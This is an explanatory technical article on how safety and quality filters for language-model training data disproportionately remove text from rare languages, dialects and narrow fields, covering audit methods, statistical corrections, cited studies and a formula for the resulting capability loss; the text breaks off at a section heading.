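# How safety filters remove rare cases, and how to set thresholds for each slice of data

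## How a safety filter works and why rare cases lose most

A safety filter is a rule or program that removes data that looks harmful. Companies that build large language models, AI systems that learn to write from very large collections of text, run these filters before training. The filters remove material ranging from pornography and personal data to technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the removal of not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal details from the model's training text. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI also reports using safety classifiers to limit harmful content.

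Developers filter training data because dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from a model once the model has learned it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that training a model to refuse leaves the underlying ability in place, where users can still reach it with adversarial prompts or a little extra training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes a filter tested at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives a similar reason. Such filters can work. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), models trained without text related to biological threats resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering among the safety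 measures that signatories of the European Union's code build into a model's lifecycle.

*DETER* (2026), a study of how to suppress medical knowledge during training, describes both kinds of filtering error. The filter misses some target documents, which then go into training, and it removes useful documents from neighbouring subjects. The loss of harmless text often looks small when averaged over a whole corpus, but a filter can remove nearly all the harmless text in a rare language or a narrow scientific field while hardly changing that average.

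### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most filters use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to give each document a score. The filter then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues added an earlier step that needs less computation. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, so more than 90% of the corpus never reached the classifier. The classifier scored the remaining documents in chunks, and the filter removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

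One team set its threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the data for the final stage of training. Chen and colleagues used 0.939. These thresholds can't be compared directly because they come from different classifiers. A threshold can be read as a level of risk only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the documents with a score of 0.3 are hazardous. Otherwise developers have to judge a threshold by its consequences.

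Four rates describe those consequences:

- Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter removes.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter removes.
- Precision is the share of removed items that are in fact hazardous.
- The base rate is the share of items that are hazardous before filtering.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because more harmless documents score above it. Rathi and Radford set their main threshold to maximise F1, a single number that combines precision and recall. They also compared document filtering, which removes whole documents, with token filtering, which removes single words or word pieces or leaves them out of the training signal. Token filtering reduced the unwanted ability by the same amount, with less harm to the model's ability in the neighbouring subject.

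Precision depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When hazardous material is scarce, even a filter with a low false positive rate can remove more documents wrongly than rightly. O'Brien and colleagues' word list reached 58% precision and 98% recall on a test set in which about 43% of the documents dealt with the target subject. Such documents are far rarer in ordinary web text, so the list's precision there is probably much lower.

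These rates can describe a whole corpus or one slice of it, meaning a part of the data that shares some property, such as a language, a dialect, a scientific field or a task. The word "slice" comes from work on testing classifiers, where *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) used it for parts of the data on which a model might perform poorly. The retained fraction, f, is the share of a slice's useful material left after filtering. If every harmless document counts as useful, f equals one minus the slice's false positive rate. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, use the same letter for the share of a skill's training targets that they keep.

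A filter's false positive rate can differ widely between slices. The precision and recall above imply that the word list flagged about 54% of the harmless documents in its test set, which were mostly general biology texts. The same list removed only 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus.

### Where filters act

Training data is the most familiar place for a filter, and a mistake there means that the model has less to learn from.

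Filters are also used on test sets, where a mistake can remove the examples that would have revealed a weakness. Filters unrelated to safety can also cause this. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test set for identifying the language of a text and used an automatic tool to remove stray English lines. They had to exempt Scottish Gaelic, Irish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because the tool mistook too many lines in those languages for English.

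After a model's release, classifiers called guardrails monitor its inputs or outputs and block some requests, and similar classifiers can decide which usage records people keep for review. Recall varies from slice to slice here too. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of one guardrail at different thresholds. The system answered very few of the harmful prompts in AdvBench at almost any threshold, but the share of harmful XSTest prompts it answered rose substantially with the threshold.

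The problem gets worse when one classifier is used in more than one of these places. *DETER* used the same classifier to select the training data and to divide up part of the evaluation data, and warns that the two may share blind spots. A dialect that the classifier wrongly flags would then be scarce in both the training data and the tests.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 10,000,000 documents, of which 1% are hazardous. The filter's recall is 95% everywhere. Its false positive rate is 2% in most of the corpus, but 90% in one rare slice of 5,000 documents. The slice is also 1% hazardous, so it has 50 hazardous documents and 4,950 harmless ones.

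| | Bulk of the corpus | Rare slice | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 9,995,000 | 5,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmless documents | 9,895,050 | 4,950 | 9,900,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 197,901 | 4,455 | 202,356 |
| Hazardous documents removed (rounded) | 94,952 | 48 | 95,000 |
| False positive rate | 2.00% | 90% | 2.04% |
| Precision | 32% | 1% | 32% |
| Retained fraction (f) | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

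The filter removes about 3% of the corpus, and a developer who looks only at the right-hand column will find nothing alarming. The overall false positive rate is the average of the slices' rates, weighted by the number of harmless documents in each slice. The rare slice holds 0.05% of all harmless documents, so its 90% false positive rate adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. Even if the filter removed every harmless document in that slice, the overall rate would rise only to 2.05%.

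Inside the slice, the filter kept 495 of the 4,950 harmless documents. Of the roughly 4,500 documents it removed, about one in 95 was hazardous. Real classifiers can be nearly this imprecise. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model recheck 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severely harmful. The stronger model confirmed the rating for 2.7% of them and judged 61% benign.

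A slice as small as 5,000 documents is also realistic. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) presents a web corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 474 of them have more than 1,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

### Three reasons why a slice shrinks

A slice can lose 90% of its data for three different reasons, which call for different responses. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which reason applies.

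The slice may really contain a lot of hazardous material. If 4,500 of the 5,000 documents were hazardous and the filter had its ordinary false positive rate of 2%, it would remove 4,275 hazardous documents and 10 harmless ones. The slice would shrink by 86%, yet f would still be 0.98. In this case the filter is working as intended, and a looser threshold would mostly put hazardous text back into training. But it is hard to agree on what counts as hazardous. Chen and colleagues point out that general scientific knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and they leave open how far a filter can separate the two. Much of what O'Brien and colleagues removed was biomedical and virology research. A strict developer might be content to lose that research, but a medical user would miss it.

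The classifier may instead be wrong about the slice, as it is in the worked example. O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of the text their filter removed. Besides virology, the samples include a news report on oil prices that mentions a coronavirus variant, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect software from reverse engineering. They also include a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of them about drought monitoring. The researchers suggest that the classifier had trained only on English, so translation tasks confused it. I expect the same problem wherever a slice is missing from the labelled examples, because the classifier then has little to judge by except surface resemblance.

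Finally, many of the documents may never have belonged to the slice. Penedo and colleagues describe how this happens to small languages that have a large, closely related neighbour. Suppose the small language has 500 documents on the web and the neighbour has 1,000,000. If a language identifier mislabels 0.5% of the neighbour's documents as the small language, it adds 5,000 false members, and more than 90% of the slice is then in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report contamination this high in some real corpora. By their measure, roughly a third of about 1,900 languages had contamination above 10%.

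If a filter removed only those misplaced documents, the slice would appear to have lost most of its data, even though no text in the small language was removed. Documents in the small language may also carry the neighbour's label, and if a filter removes them, the small slice's count does not change. Better language identification would help, but published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how good developers' current tools are. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested a version of GlotLID, the identifier that Penedo and colleagues used. On the languages it covers, it averaged an F1 of 96.5 out of 100 on a standard set of clean, professionally translated text, but 68.6 on their own set of web text.

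These causes can occur together in one slice, and someone usually has to read a sample of the removed documents to separate them.

### Why the size of the slice matters

Suppose a slice a thousand times larger than the rare one also loses 90% of its harmless documents. Both slices have a retained fraction of 0.1, but the larger one still has 495,000 harmless documents, while the rare one has 495.

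A model has little to learn from so few documents, and the remaining documents may also be very uniform. In the corpus of Penedo and colleagues, 70% of the language-script combinations get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Filtering out the ordinary web pages from such a slice may remove most of its everyday language.

The same documents also have to supply the test items, which makes testing harder. Setting aside a fifth of the 495 gives 99 test documents, and differences measured on so few are hard to tell from chance. *FreaAI* (2021), which presents a tool for finding weak spots in classifiers, gives an example with a slice of only 21 records. The classifier was right 76.7% of the time overall, and its accuracy on the slice would have had to drop to 57.1%, or 12 correct answers, for the gap to be statistically significant. It got 14 right, or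 66.7%, so the gap was not significant. Small slices can also produce false alarms. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* warns that a search for the worst-performing slices tends to turn up small ones that look bad by chance.

The rare slice also provides little data for correcting the filter. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the unfiltered corpus would contain about 5,000 from the large slice but only about five from the rare one, too few to estimate the filter's false positive rate on that slice with any confidence. Recall is even harder to check, because the rare slice had only 50 hazardous documents before filtering and has two or three afterward. The 4,455 harmless documents that the classifier wrongly flagged are the most useful evidence of its mistakes, but a developer who has deleted them cannot use them to retrain it.

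## Measuring what a filter removes from each slice

An audit measures how much useful text a filter removes from each slice. It has to start before the filter runs, because nobody can count or read deleted documents. The auditor first defines the slices, records a score for every document, and estimates the fraction retained in each slice, with a margin of error. The auditor then compares that fraction with a reference group's, corrects for the number of comparisons, and has people read a sample of the removed text. Researchers have published several audits of web-text filters since 2021, and the weaknesses of those audits show what can go wrong at each step.

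### Defining slices and keeping records

Developers should choose the slices before they see any results, because otherwise they can easily report whichever groups look worst or best. A slice label can come from a web domain, a language identifier or the people a text names. *AboutMe* (2024) used self-descriptions from websites to study filters for English data.

The labels contain errors too. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier trained on tweets to search 12 training corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak and that other studies call African American Vernacular English. Three native speakers then read about 1,050 of the documents that the classifier had picked out of C4, a large corpus of English web pages. They found features of the variety in 45% of the documents that the classifier gave a probability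 of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those it gave more than 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so an audit of this slice partly measures how a filter treats keyword spam.

The record for each document should include its slice labels, its score, the threshold, the filter version and, if the filter is a word list, the word that matched. With the scores, a developer can calculate how much of each slice any other threshold would remove, without running the classifier again. Kept documents need scores too, since a stricter threshold would remove some of them. The removed text may be dangerous, but a developer can restrict access to it and still let auditors use the scores and labels.

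C4 shows how much such records help. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published three versions of the corpus with *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The first has 1.1 billion documents and almost no cleaning. The second has 395 million, after every cleaning step except the banned-word filter. The third has 365 million, after that filter as well. The filter removes any document that contains even one word from a list of mostly sexual words.

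The last two versions show that the list removed 7.6% of documents but 21% of the text, counted in tokens (words and punctuation marks). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed, so audits should count both documents and tokens. A long document has more chances to contain a banned word, so a slice of long documents will tend to lose more even if its language is no coarser.

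All three versions had already passed through a program that kept only pages it identified as English, so comparing them can't show what that program removed. It could have removed much of the text in an unusual dialect. An audit should therefore measure every step against the same unfiltered text.

### Estimating the retained fraction

It is easy to count how many documents survive in a slice. The retained fraction, f, takes more work because it covers only useful material, and someone has to judge what is useful. The cheapest way is to read a random sample from the kept pile and another from the removed pile. If the filter kept K documents and removed R, and readers judge a share h_K of the kept sample and h_R of the removed sample to be harmless, then:

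f = (K × h_K) / (K × h_K + R × h_R)

In the worked example, the filter removed 4,503 of the 5,000 documents in the rare slice and kept 497. Readers would find nearly all the documents harmless in both groups, which gives an f of about 0.10. In the slice that really was 90% hazardous, the filter removed 4,285 documents and kept 715. If readers found no harmless documents among 200 removed ones and 137 among 200 kept ones, the formula would give an f of 1, close to the true value of 0.98.

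Each estimate needs an interval. If a sample of 200 contains no harmless documents, their true share could still be as high as about 1.5%. In the hazardous slice, that would mean the filter removed about 64 harmless documents, so f could be as low as 0.88.

If auditors instead draw harmless documents at random from the whole unfiltered slice and check what share p the filter keeps, they can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions:

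[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of documents sampled, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the filter keeps 20 of 200, f is 0.10 and the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.15. If it keeps 2 of 20, f is still 0.10 but the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30, which is too wide to act on without other evidence, such as data from related slices.

### Comparing with a reference group

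A 10% loss in one slice may be normal for the filter or a sign of bias, depending on how much other slices lose. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents in African American Language in the C4 corpus before its word list was applied and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%, which is about five times the rate for the corpus as a whole. Dodge and colleagues had already concluded that the list most affects text in minority dialects and text about LGBTQ+ people.

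Rap lyrics, many of which contain banned words, explain only a little of the gap. Deas and colleagues found overlap with known lyrics in nearly 15% of the slice's documents before the list was applied and 12% after. These shares imply that the list still removed about 35% of the documents without such overlap. The loose slice labels are a more serious problem, because nobody knows how much of the 37% was keyword spam.

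Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They identified the people named in each sample and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, an open database. The table gives the share of mentions each filter removed, averaged over the samples. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term, and it also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

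| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 22,185 | 15,272 | 5,292 |
| Sexual word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
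| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The sexual word list used for C4 removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men. But it kept 95.8% of the mentions of women and 97.7% of the mentions of men, a ratio of 0.98, because even a strong bias removes little text when a filter removes very little overall. An audit should report both ratios. The ratio of removal rates is better for detecting bias in a filter, and the ratio of retained fractions is better for judging how much text a model loses.

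The quality filters removed far more and affected men more. They remove documents that don't resemble a reference collection, here either Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had recommended (OpenWebText). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged. Because it was less likely to remove a flagged sentence than an ordinary one, it is a poor substitute for a safety filter. A developer who audits only the safety filter may miss the step that causes most of the data loss.

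Some of the table's small percentages are uncertain because they represent few mentions. For Perspective API, 0.11% of 5,292 is only about six mentions per sample, so its apparent near-equal treatment of the four groups may not be reliable.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, most of them quality filters, on web pages in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen, including the one toxicity classifier and the language identifier, gave lower average scores to African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. In a second test, on African American Language alone, 11 filters scored transcripts of speech higher than tweets and song lyrics.

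These results are weaker than the count of 13 out of 16 suggests. For each filter, the researchers published average scores on a common scale, not the share of documents removed. A filter removes only the documents that score below its threshold, so it could show a clear gap in scores and still remove the two varieties at similar rates. The slice labels may also be unreliable. The test used pages to which the tweet-trained classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, but when readers checked C4 documents in that range, they found the variety in fewer than a third. If these pages had a similar mix, some of the low scores went to keyword lists that a quality filter ought to reject.

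### Choosing the right denominator

A slice's removal rate is the number of documents removed from it divided by the total number of documents in it. Using any other denominator can give a very different result. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, has this problem.

Researchers ran four filters and three guardrails on sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents and compared how often each system flagged mentions of different groups. The sexual word list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people, against 48.5% for cisgender people. The three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions at least about one and a half times as often as cisgender mentions. The most extreme figures were for sentences that mention Central Americans. The word list flagged 99.3% of them, and Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged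 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

The researchers describe the set behind these rates as 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the rates don't show that a filter would delete nearly all web text about Central America. Rates among flagged sentences can also rank two groups in the opposite order from rates among all sentences. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 sentences. All the filters together flag 200 sentences in group A, 160 of them because of the sexual word list, and 600 in group B, 300 of them because of that list. The list's rate is then 80% for A and 50% for B among flagged sentences, but 1.6% for A and 3% for B among all sentences.

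The earlier audit by Stranisci and Hardmeier used the same release of Common Crawl and the same sexual word list. The list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions of named people.

The published rates don't quite fit the description of the set, either. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the four rates would add up to at least 100% in every group. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so some of those sentences must have passed all four filters at the thresholds used for those rates. The paper does not explain why. The comparison between groups may still be informative, but these percentages don't measure losses from a corpus.

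Stranisci and colleagues also conclude that all the systems flag marginalized groups too often, but only one of the four filters did this for transgender mentions. The hate-speech word list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender mentions (3.5% against 5.7%). For each of the other two filters, the rates for transgender and cisgender mentions differed by less than three percentage points.

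The Central American figure is also weak because the paper doesn't say how many sentences or documents it is based on. All the regions together had 9,975 sentences. The hate-speech list flagged 0.2% of the Central American ones, which means there were at least 400, since one match in a smaller set would round to 0.3% or more. But those sentences may come from very few pages. Nearly all of them contained a sexual word, while hardly any matched the hate-speech list. A handful of adult sites that repeat the same phrases would produce this pattern, though that is only a guess.

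Repetition matters because the Wilson interval treats each sentence as a separate piece of evidence. If each page contributes m sentences, and ρ measures how alike sentences from the same page are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the effective sample size is roughly:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 400 sentences from 10 pages and a ρ of 0.9, the effective sample size is about 11. The researchers allowed for this when they measured agreement between systems, by resampling whole documents, but not when they calculated flag rates, for which they used ordinary Wilson intervals. Auditors should report the number of source documents, and preferably source websites, next to every rate.

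### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit of 200 slices will produce about 10 false alarms at the usual 5% level even if the filter treats every slice alike. Stranisci and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by the number of comparisons. The auditor then flags that slice and every slice ranked before it.

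Suppose five slices have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three slices pass. The fourth doesn't, although it would have counted as significant on its own.

The correction makes it harder to detect a real loss in a small slice, which already has weak evidence, so a slice that shows no significant loss may be too small to show one. Of the 17 world regions in the audit, seven had fewer than 50 sentences, and the researchers left them out of the statistical analysis, although a filter's mistakes may matter most in the sparsest regions. Developers should list such slices with their counts and intervals and mark them as unresolved.

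### Reading the removed text

To find out why a slice shrank, readers should label each document in a sample of removals as hazardous, harmless but misjudged, or never part of the slice. They should follow a written rule and not see the filter's scores. At least one of them should know the slice's language or field well.

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and say whether they would remove the document. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One of the filters, a toxicity classifier, had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

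The 88.5% figure doesn't show what share of a filter's removals are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest cases. The students also judged each document from one sentence and were told to weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. Readers told instead to keep anything risky out of a training corpus might have removed far more.

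The two students agreed on 85% of judgments, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both wanted to keep most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. Some of their reasons conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. One of those 22 was an advertisement for call girls. A written rule won't end such disagreements, but it will let developers see where they occur. Developers should put disputed documents in a separate group.

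Reading the removed text can also show that a filter is working as intended. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of people whose mentions were removed by word lists and toxicity classifiers. Among Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Some of the gap in removal between men and women therefore comes from sexual text, which the sexual word list is meant to remove. A developer who wants no pornography in a corpus may accept that part of the gap. Comparing men and women in the same occupation would show how much bias remains.

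Deas and colleagues found that the C4 word list removed many texts that their readers considered unsuitable for a language model to produce, but missed many others. The readers judged 29% of the remaining documents in the slice unsuitable, including some that disguised a banned word with asterisks or an altered spelling.

### Why classifiers make more mistakes on rare slices

Word lists can remove harmless documents because banned words can also have innocent uses. The five most common matches for Stranisci and Hardmeier's hate-speech list included "married to" and "of white". The most common matches for their sexual list included "dick", which is also a man's name. These false matches remove a small share of documents from a large, varied slice, but in a narrow slice the same word may appear in nearly every document, as "slave" would in a collection on the history of slavery.

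Classifiers meant to assess a whole passage can still be affected by its style. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested this on safety filters for text-to-image systems. They took 4,616 prompts in standard American English, about half of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with a standard version that had the same meaning.

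They also made a control version of each prompt by adding random typing errors until it differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a model that represents meaning as numbers. If a filter is only reacting to unfamiliar text, the errors should affect it about as much as the dialect does. The table shows how often one filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged harmless prompts, and the recall of two other filters on harmful prompts.

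| Variety of English | NSFW-T: false positive rate | NSFW-T: same, with typing errors instead of dialect | LatentGuard: recall | OpenAI Moderation: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | – | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 15.6% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 15.5% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 16.0% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
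| Jamaican | 8.0% | 15.4% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

Typing errors hardly changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, while Chicano English nearly tripled it, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the increase. The filters were more lenient on some dialects. NSFW-T flagged harmless Jamaican prompts half as often as harmless standard ones. OpenAI's filter missed more harmful prompts in most of the dialects, and it caught fewer in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% against 31.9%). Developers who assume that filters are always too strict on dialects could loosen a threshold that already lets harmful text through.

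The main weakness of this experiment is that a language model wrote the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them. The model changed word choice as well as grammar. A prompt about a boy doing a dynamic jump trick on a skateboard became one about a boy "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The filter may have reacted to slang, or even to the word "sick", as much as to African American grammar. When Kim and colleagues had another model translate the prompts back into standard English, they found very little change in meaning or toxicity, but this doesn't show whether real speakers write like the dialect prompts.

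Some quality filters remove text with high perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, so they could penalize a dialect regardless of content. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how nine models process matched texts in standard and African American English. Average loss was 0.56 nats per token higher on the African American English texts, which corresponds to about 1.75 times the perplexity. The models were also less accurate on dialect questions, and splitting words into single characters did not eliminate the gap, which suggests that the way models divide up unusual spellings is not the only cause.

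Yang also tested 10 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Eight treated the two varieties differently, but their preference depended on the task. On their own, words found only in dialect texts scored higher than words found only in standard ones. This evidence is indirect, because Yang trained no models and tested no data filters, but it fits the uneven results for image prompts. It also means that auditors can't infer one classifier's bias from another's.

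Classifiers also learn from human labels, and annotators may misjudge speech they don't know. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech classifiers reproduced their annotators' stereotypes. Recruiting annotators who know the slice should help correct these errors, but they may still disagree about what counts as harmful. Deas and colleagues used three readers, all native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics or language technology. The readers agreed well on whether a text had features of the language (kappa 0.75), but much less on whether a language model could appropriately produce the text (kappa 0.19). They agreed no better than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes.

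Finally, a language identifier may mislabel a text before the safety filter runs. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for difficult cases of language identification, focuses on what it calls language cousins, such as Czech and Slovak or Norwegian and Danish. Earlier studies that it cites found that one of the most common errors in web corpora is mistaking a smaller language for its larger cousin. Some sentences, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), are correct in both Czech and Slovak, so an identifier would need to see the rest of the page to tell which language it is.

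A corpus builder who wants only one language will discard pages that the language identifier assigns to another. Dialect slices can contain mislabeled text, just as slices for small languages do. For example, the classifier used by Deas and colleagues labeled a passage of Hawaiian Creole as African American Language. Auditors can check for these errors by having a speaker read samples from neighboring slices as well as the slice they care about.

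### What retraining repaired

If a classifier makes mistakes because its training data contains too little of a dialect, adding more of that dialect should reduce them. Kim and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers with the same architecture as NSFW-T. They kept the total number of training prompts fixed, varied the share in standard English, and repeated each experiment 10 times with different random seeds.

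They compared three ways of training. The ordinary method minimizes the average error over all examples, so a group with very few examples barely affects the result. Group-balanced sampling uses the same data but draws equally from every group in each round of training. The researchers defined 12 groups, one for the harmful and one for the harmless prompts in each of the six varieties. The third method, GroupDRO, also draws equally but replaces the average with the error of the worst group:

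minimize over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of the model with parameters θ on group g)

| Training data | Method | Accuracy on the worst group | Average gap in false positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% standard English | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.5% standard English | Group-balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 |
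| 99.5% standard English | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| 99% standard English | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 |

The classifier trained only on standard English still averaged 95% accuracy over all groups, so most of the failure was not visible in the average. Nearly all of its errors were false positives on harmless dialect prompts. This supports the researchers' view that a lack of dialect examples causes the problem, at least in this type of classifier.

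When 99.5% of the data was standard English, balanced sampling closed part of the gap, and GroupDRO added almost no further improvement. Even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain, because accuracy on the worst group had a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points between runs, and 10 runs are too few to establish a six-point difference with that much variation.

Adding a few more dialect prompts made a much larger difference. The training set had roughly 4,150 prompts, so moving from 99.5% to 99% standard English raised the number of dialect prompts from about 20 to about 40, or eight per dialect. With 40, even ordinary training almost eliminated the gap. This is encouraging for developers with a rare slice, because they can often collect 40 labeled documents.

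Real filters will probably need more than that. The harmless prompts came from a collection of image captions and the harmful ones from a separate safety benchmark, so a classifier could learn to recognize the source instead of the harm. The near-perfect scores suggest the task was easy. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and real speakers' writing varies much more. A developer who retrains a filter this way should repeat the audit on documents written by people in the slice, and check recall as well as false positives.

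## Estimating the loss of capability

An audit measures how much useful text a slice has lost, but not how much worse a model will become at handling that slice. A model trained on 90% less Slovak text loses less than 90% of its ability in Slovak, because it can learn much of the language from Czech. Developers can estimate the damage by using a formula, consulting published experiments or training small models of their own. The formula is the quickest of these methods, but the least reliable for a slice on which nobody has tested it.

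### Predicting the loss from the retained fraction

Marosi and Antal measured how well models learn a skill from only some of its examples. A language model trains by predicting the next token at each position in a text. In most of the experiments, they left the text intact, but at positions that exercise one skill they let the model learn from only a fraction f of the correct next tokens. One skill was escaping from check in chess, where the text is a list of moves and a player is in check at about 7% of positions. Other skills came from the board game Othello, strings that describe molecules, sequences of nested brackets, and ordinary web text. The largest models had 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

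They compared models at the same background loss, which is the error in predicting everything outside the skill. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Otherwise, a model might look worse at the skill only because it had learned less overall.

The formula uses odds. A success rate of 0.80 has odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. The odds at a given position are assumed to be a weighted mix of the odds for two other models, one trained on all of the skill's examples and one trained on none:

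odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The same two models give the corpus support, τ, which is how much the rest of the training data teaches the skill, in units of what the skill's own examples teach:

τ / (1 + τ) = odds(0) / odds(1)

Substituting the second equation into the first and taking logarithms gives:

change in log odds = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

Suppose a fully trained model succeeds 80% of the time and a model that never trained on the skill succeeds 34% of the time. Their odds of success are 4 and 0.52, so τ is about 0.15. A filter that keeps a tenth of the examples multiplies the fully trained model's odds by (0.1 + 0.15)/(1 + 0.15), or 0.22. This lowers the odds to 0.87 and the success rate to 47%. If τ were 0.015 instead, the success rate would fall to 31%.

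| Retained fraction (f) | Success rate if τ = 0.15 | Success rate if τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The success rates are illustrative, but both values of τ are close to measurements from chess. Corpus support was 0.15 to 0.16 early in training, at a background loss of 2.8 nats, and 0.014 to 0.015 later, at 1.85 nats. At a given background loss, it showed no trend with model size. Corpus support fell as models improved because they gained more from the skill's own examples than from everything else. A filtered model therefore falls further behind an unfiltered one as both improve.

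The formula also shows that further filtering matters when f is well above τ, because the model then learns mostly from the remaining examples. Removing half of them nearly halves the odds. Once f is well below τ, the model learns mostly from the rest of the corpus, so removing more examples changes the odds little.

The formula describes a single position or question, but a test score is an average over easy and hard ones. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on half of a test and 61% of the time on the other half, for an average of 0.80. With an f of 0.1 and a τ of 0.015, the two rates fall to 0.92 and 0.15, which average 0.53. Applying the formula directly to the 0.80 average would give 0.31. In chess, the log odds of the average score moved only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much as those of a single position. If a slice's test behaved the same way, with a factor of 0.6, its score would fall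 from 0.80 to about 0.62 instead of 0.47, or to about 0.52 instead of 0.31.

### Where the prediction works

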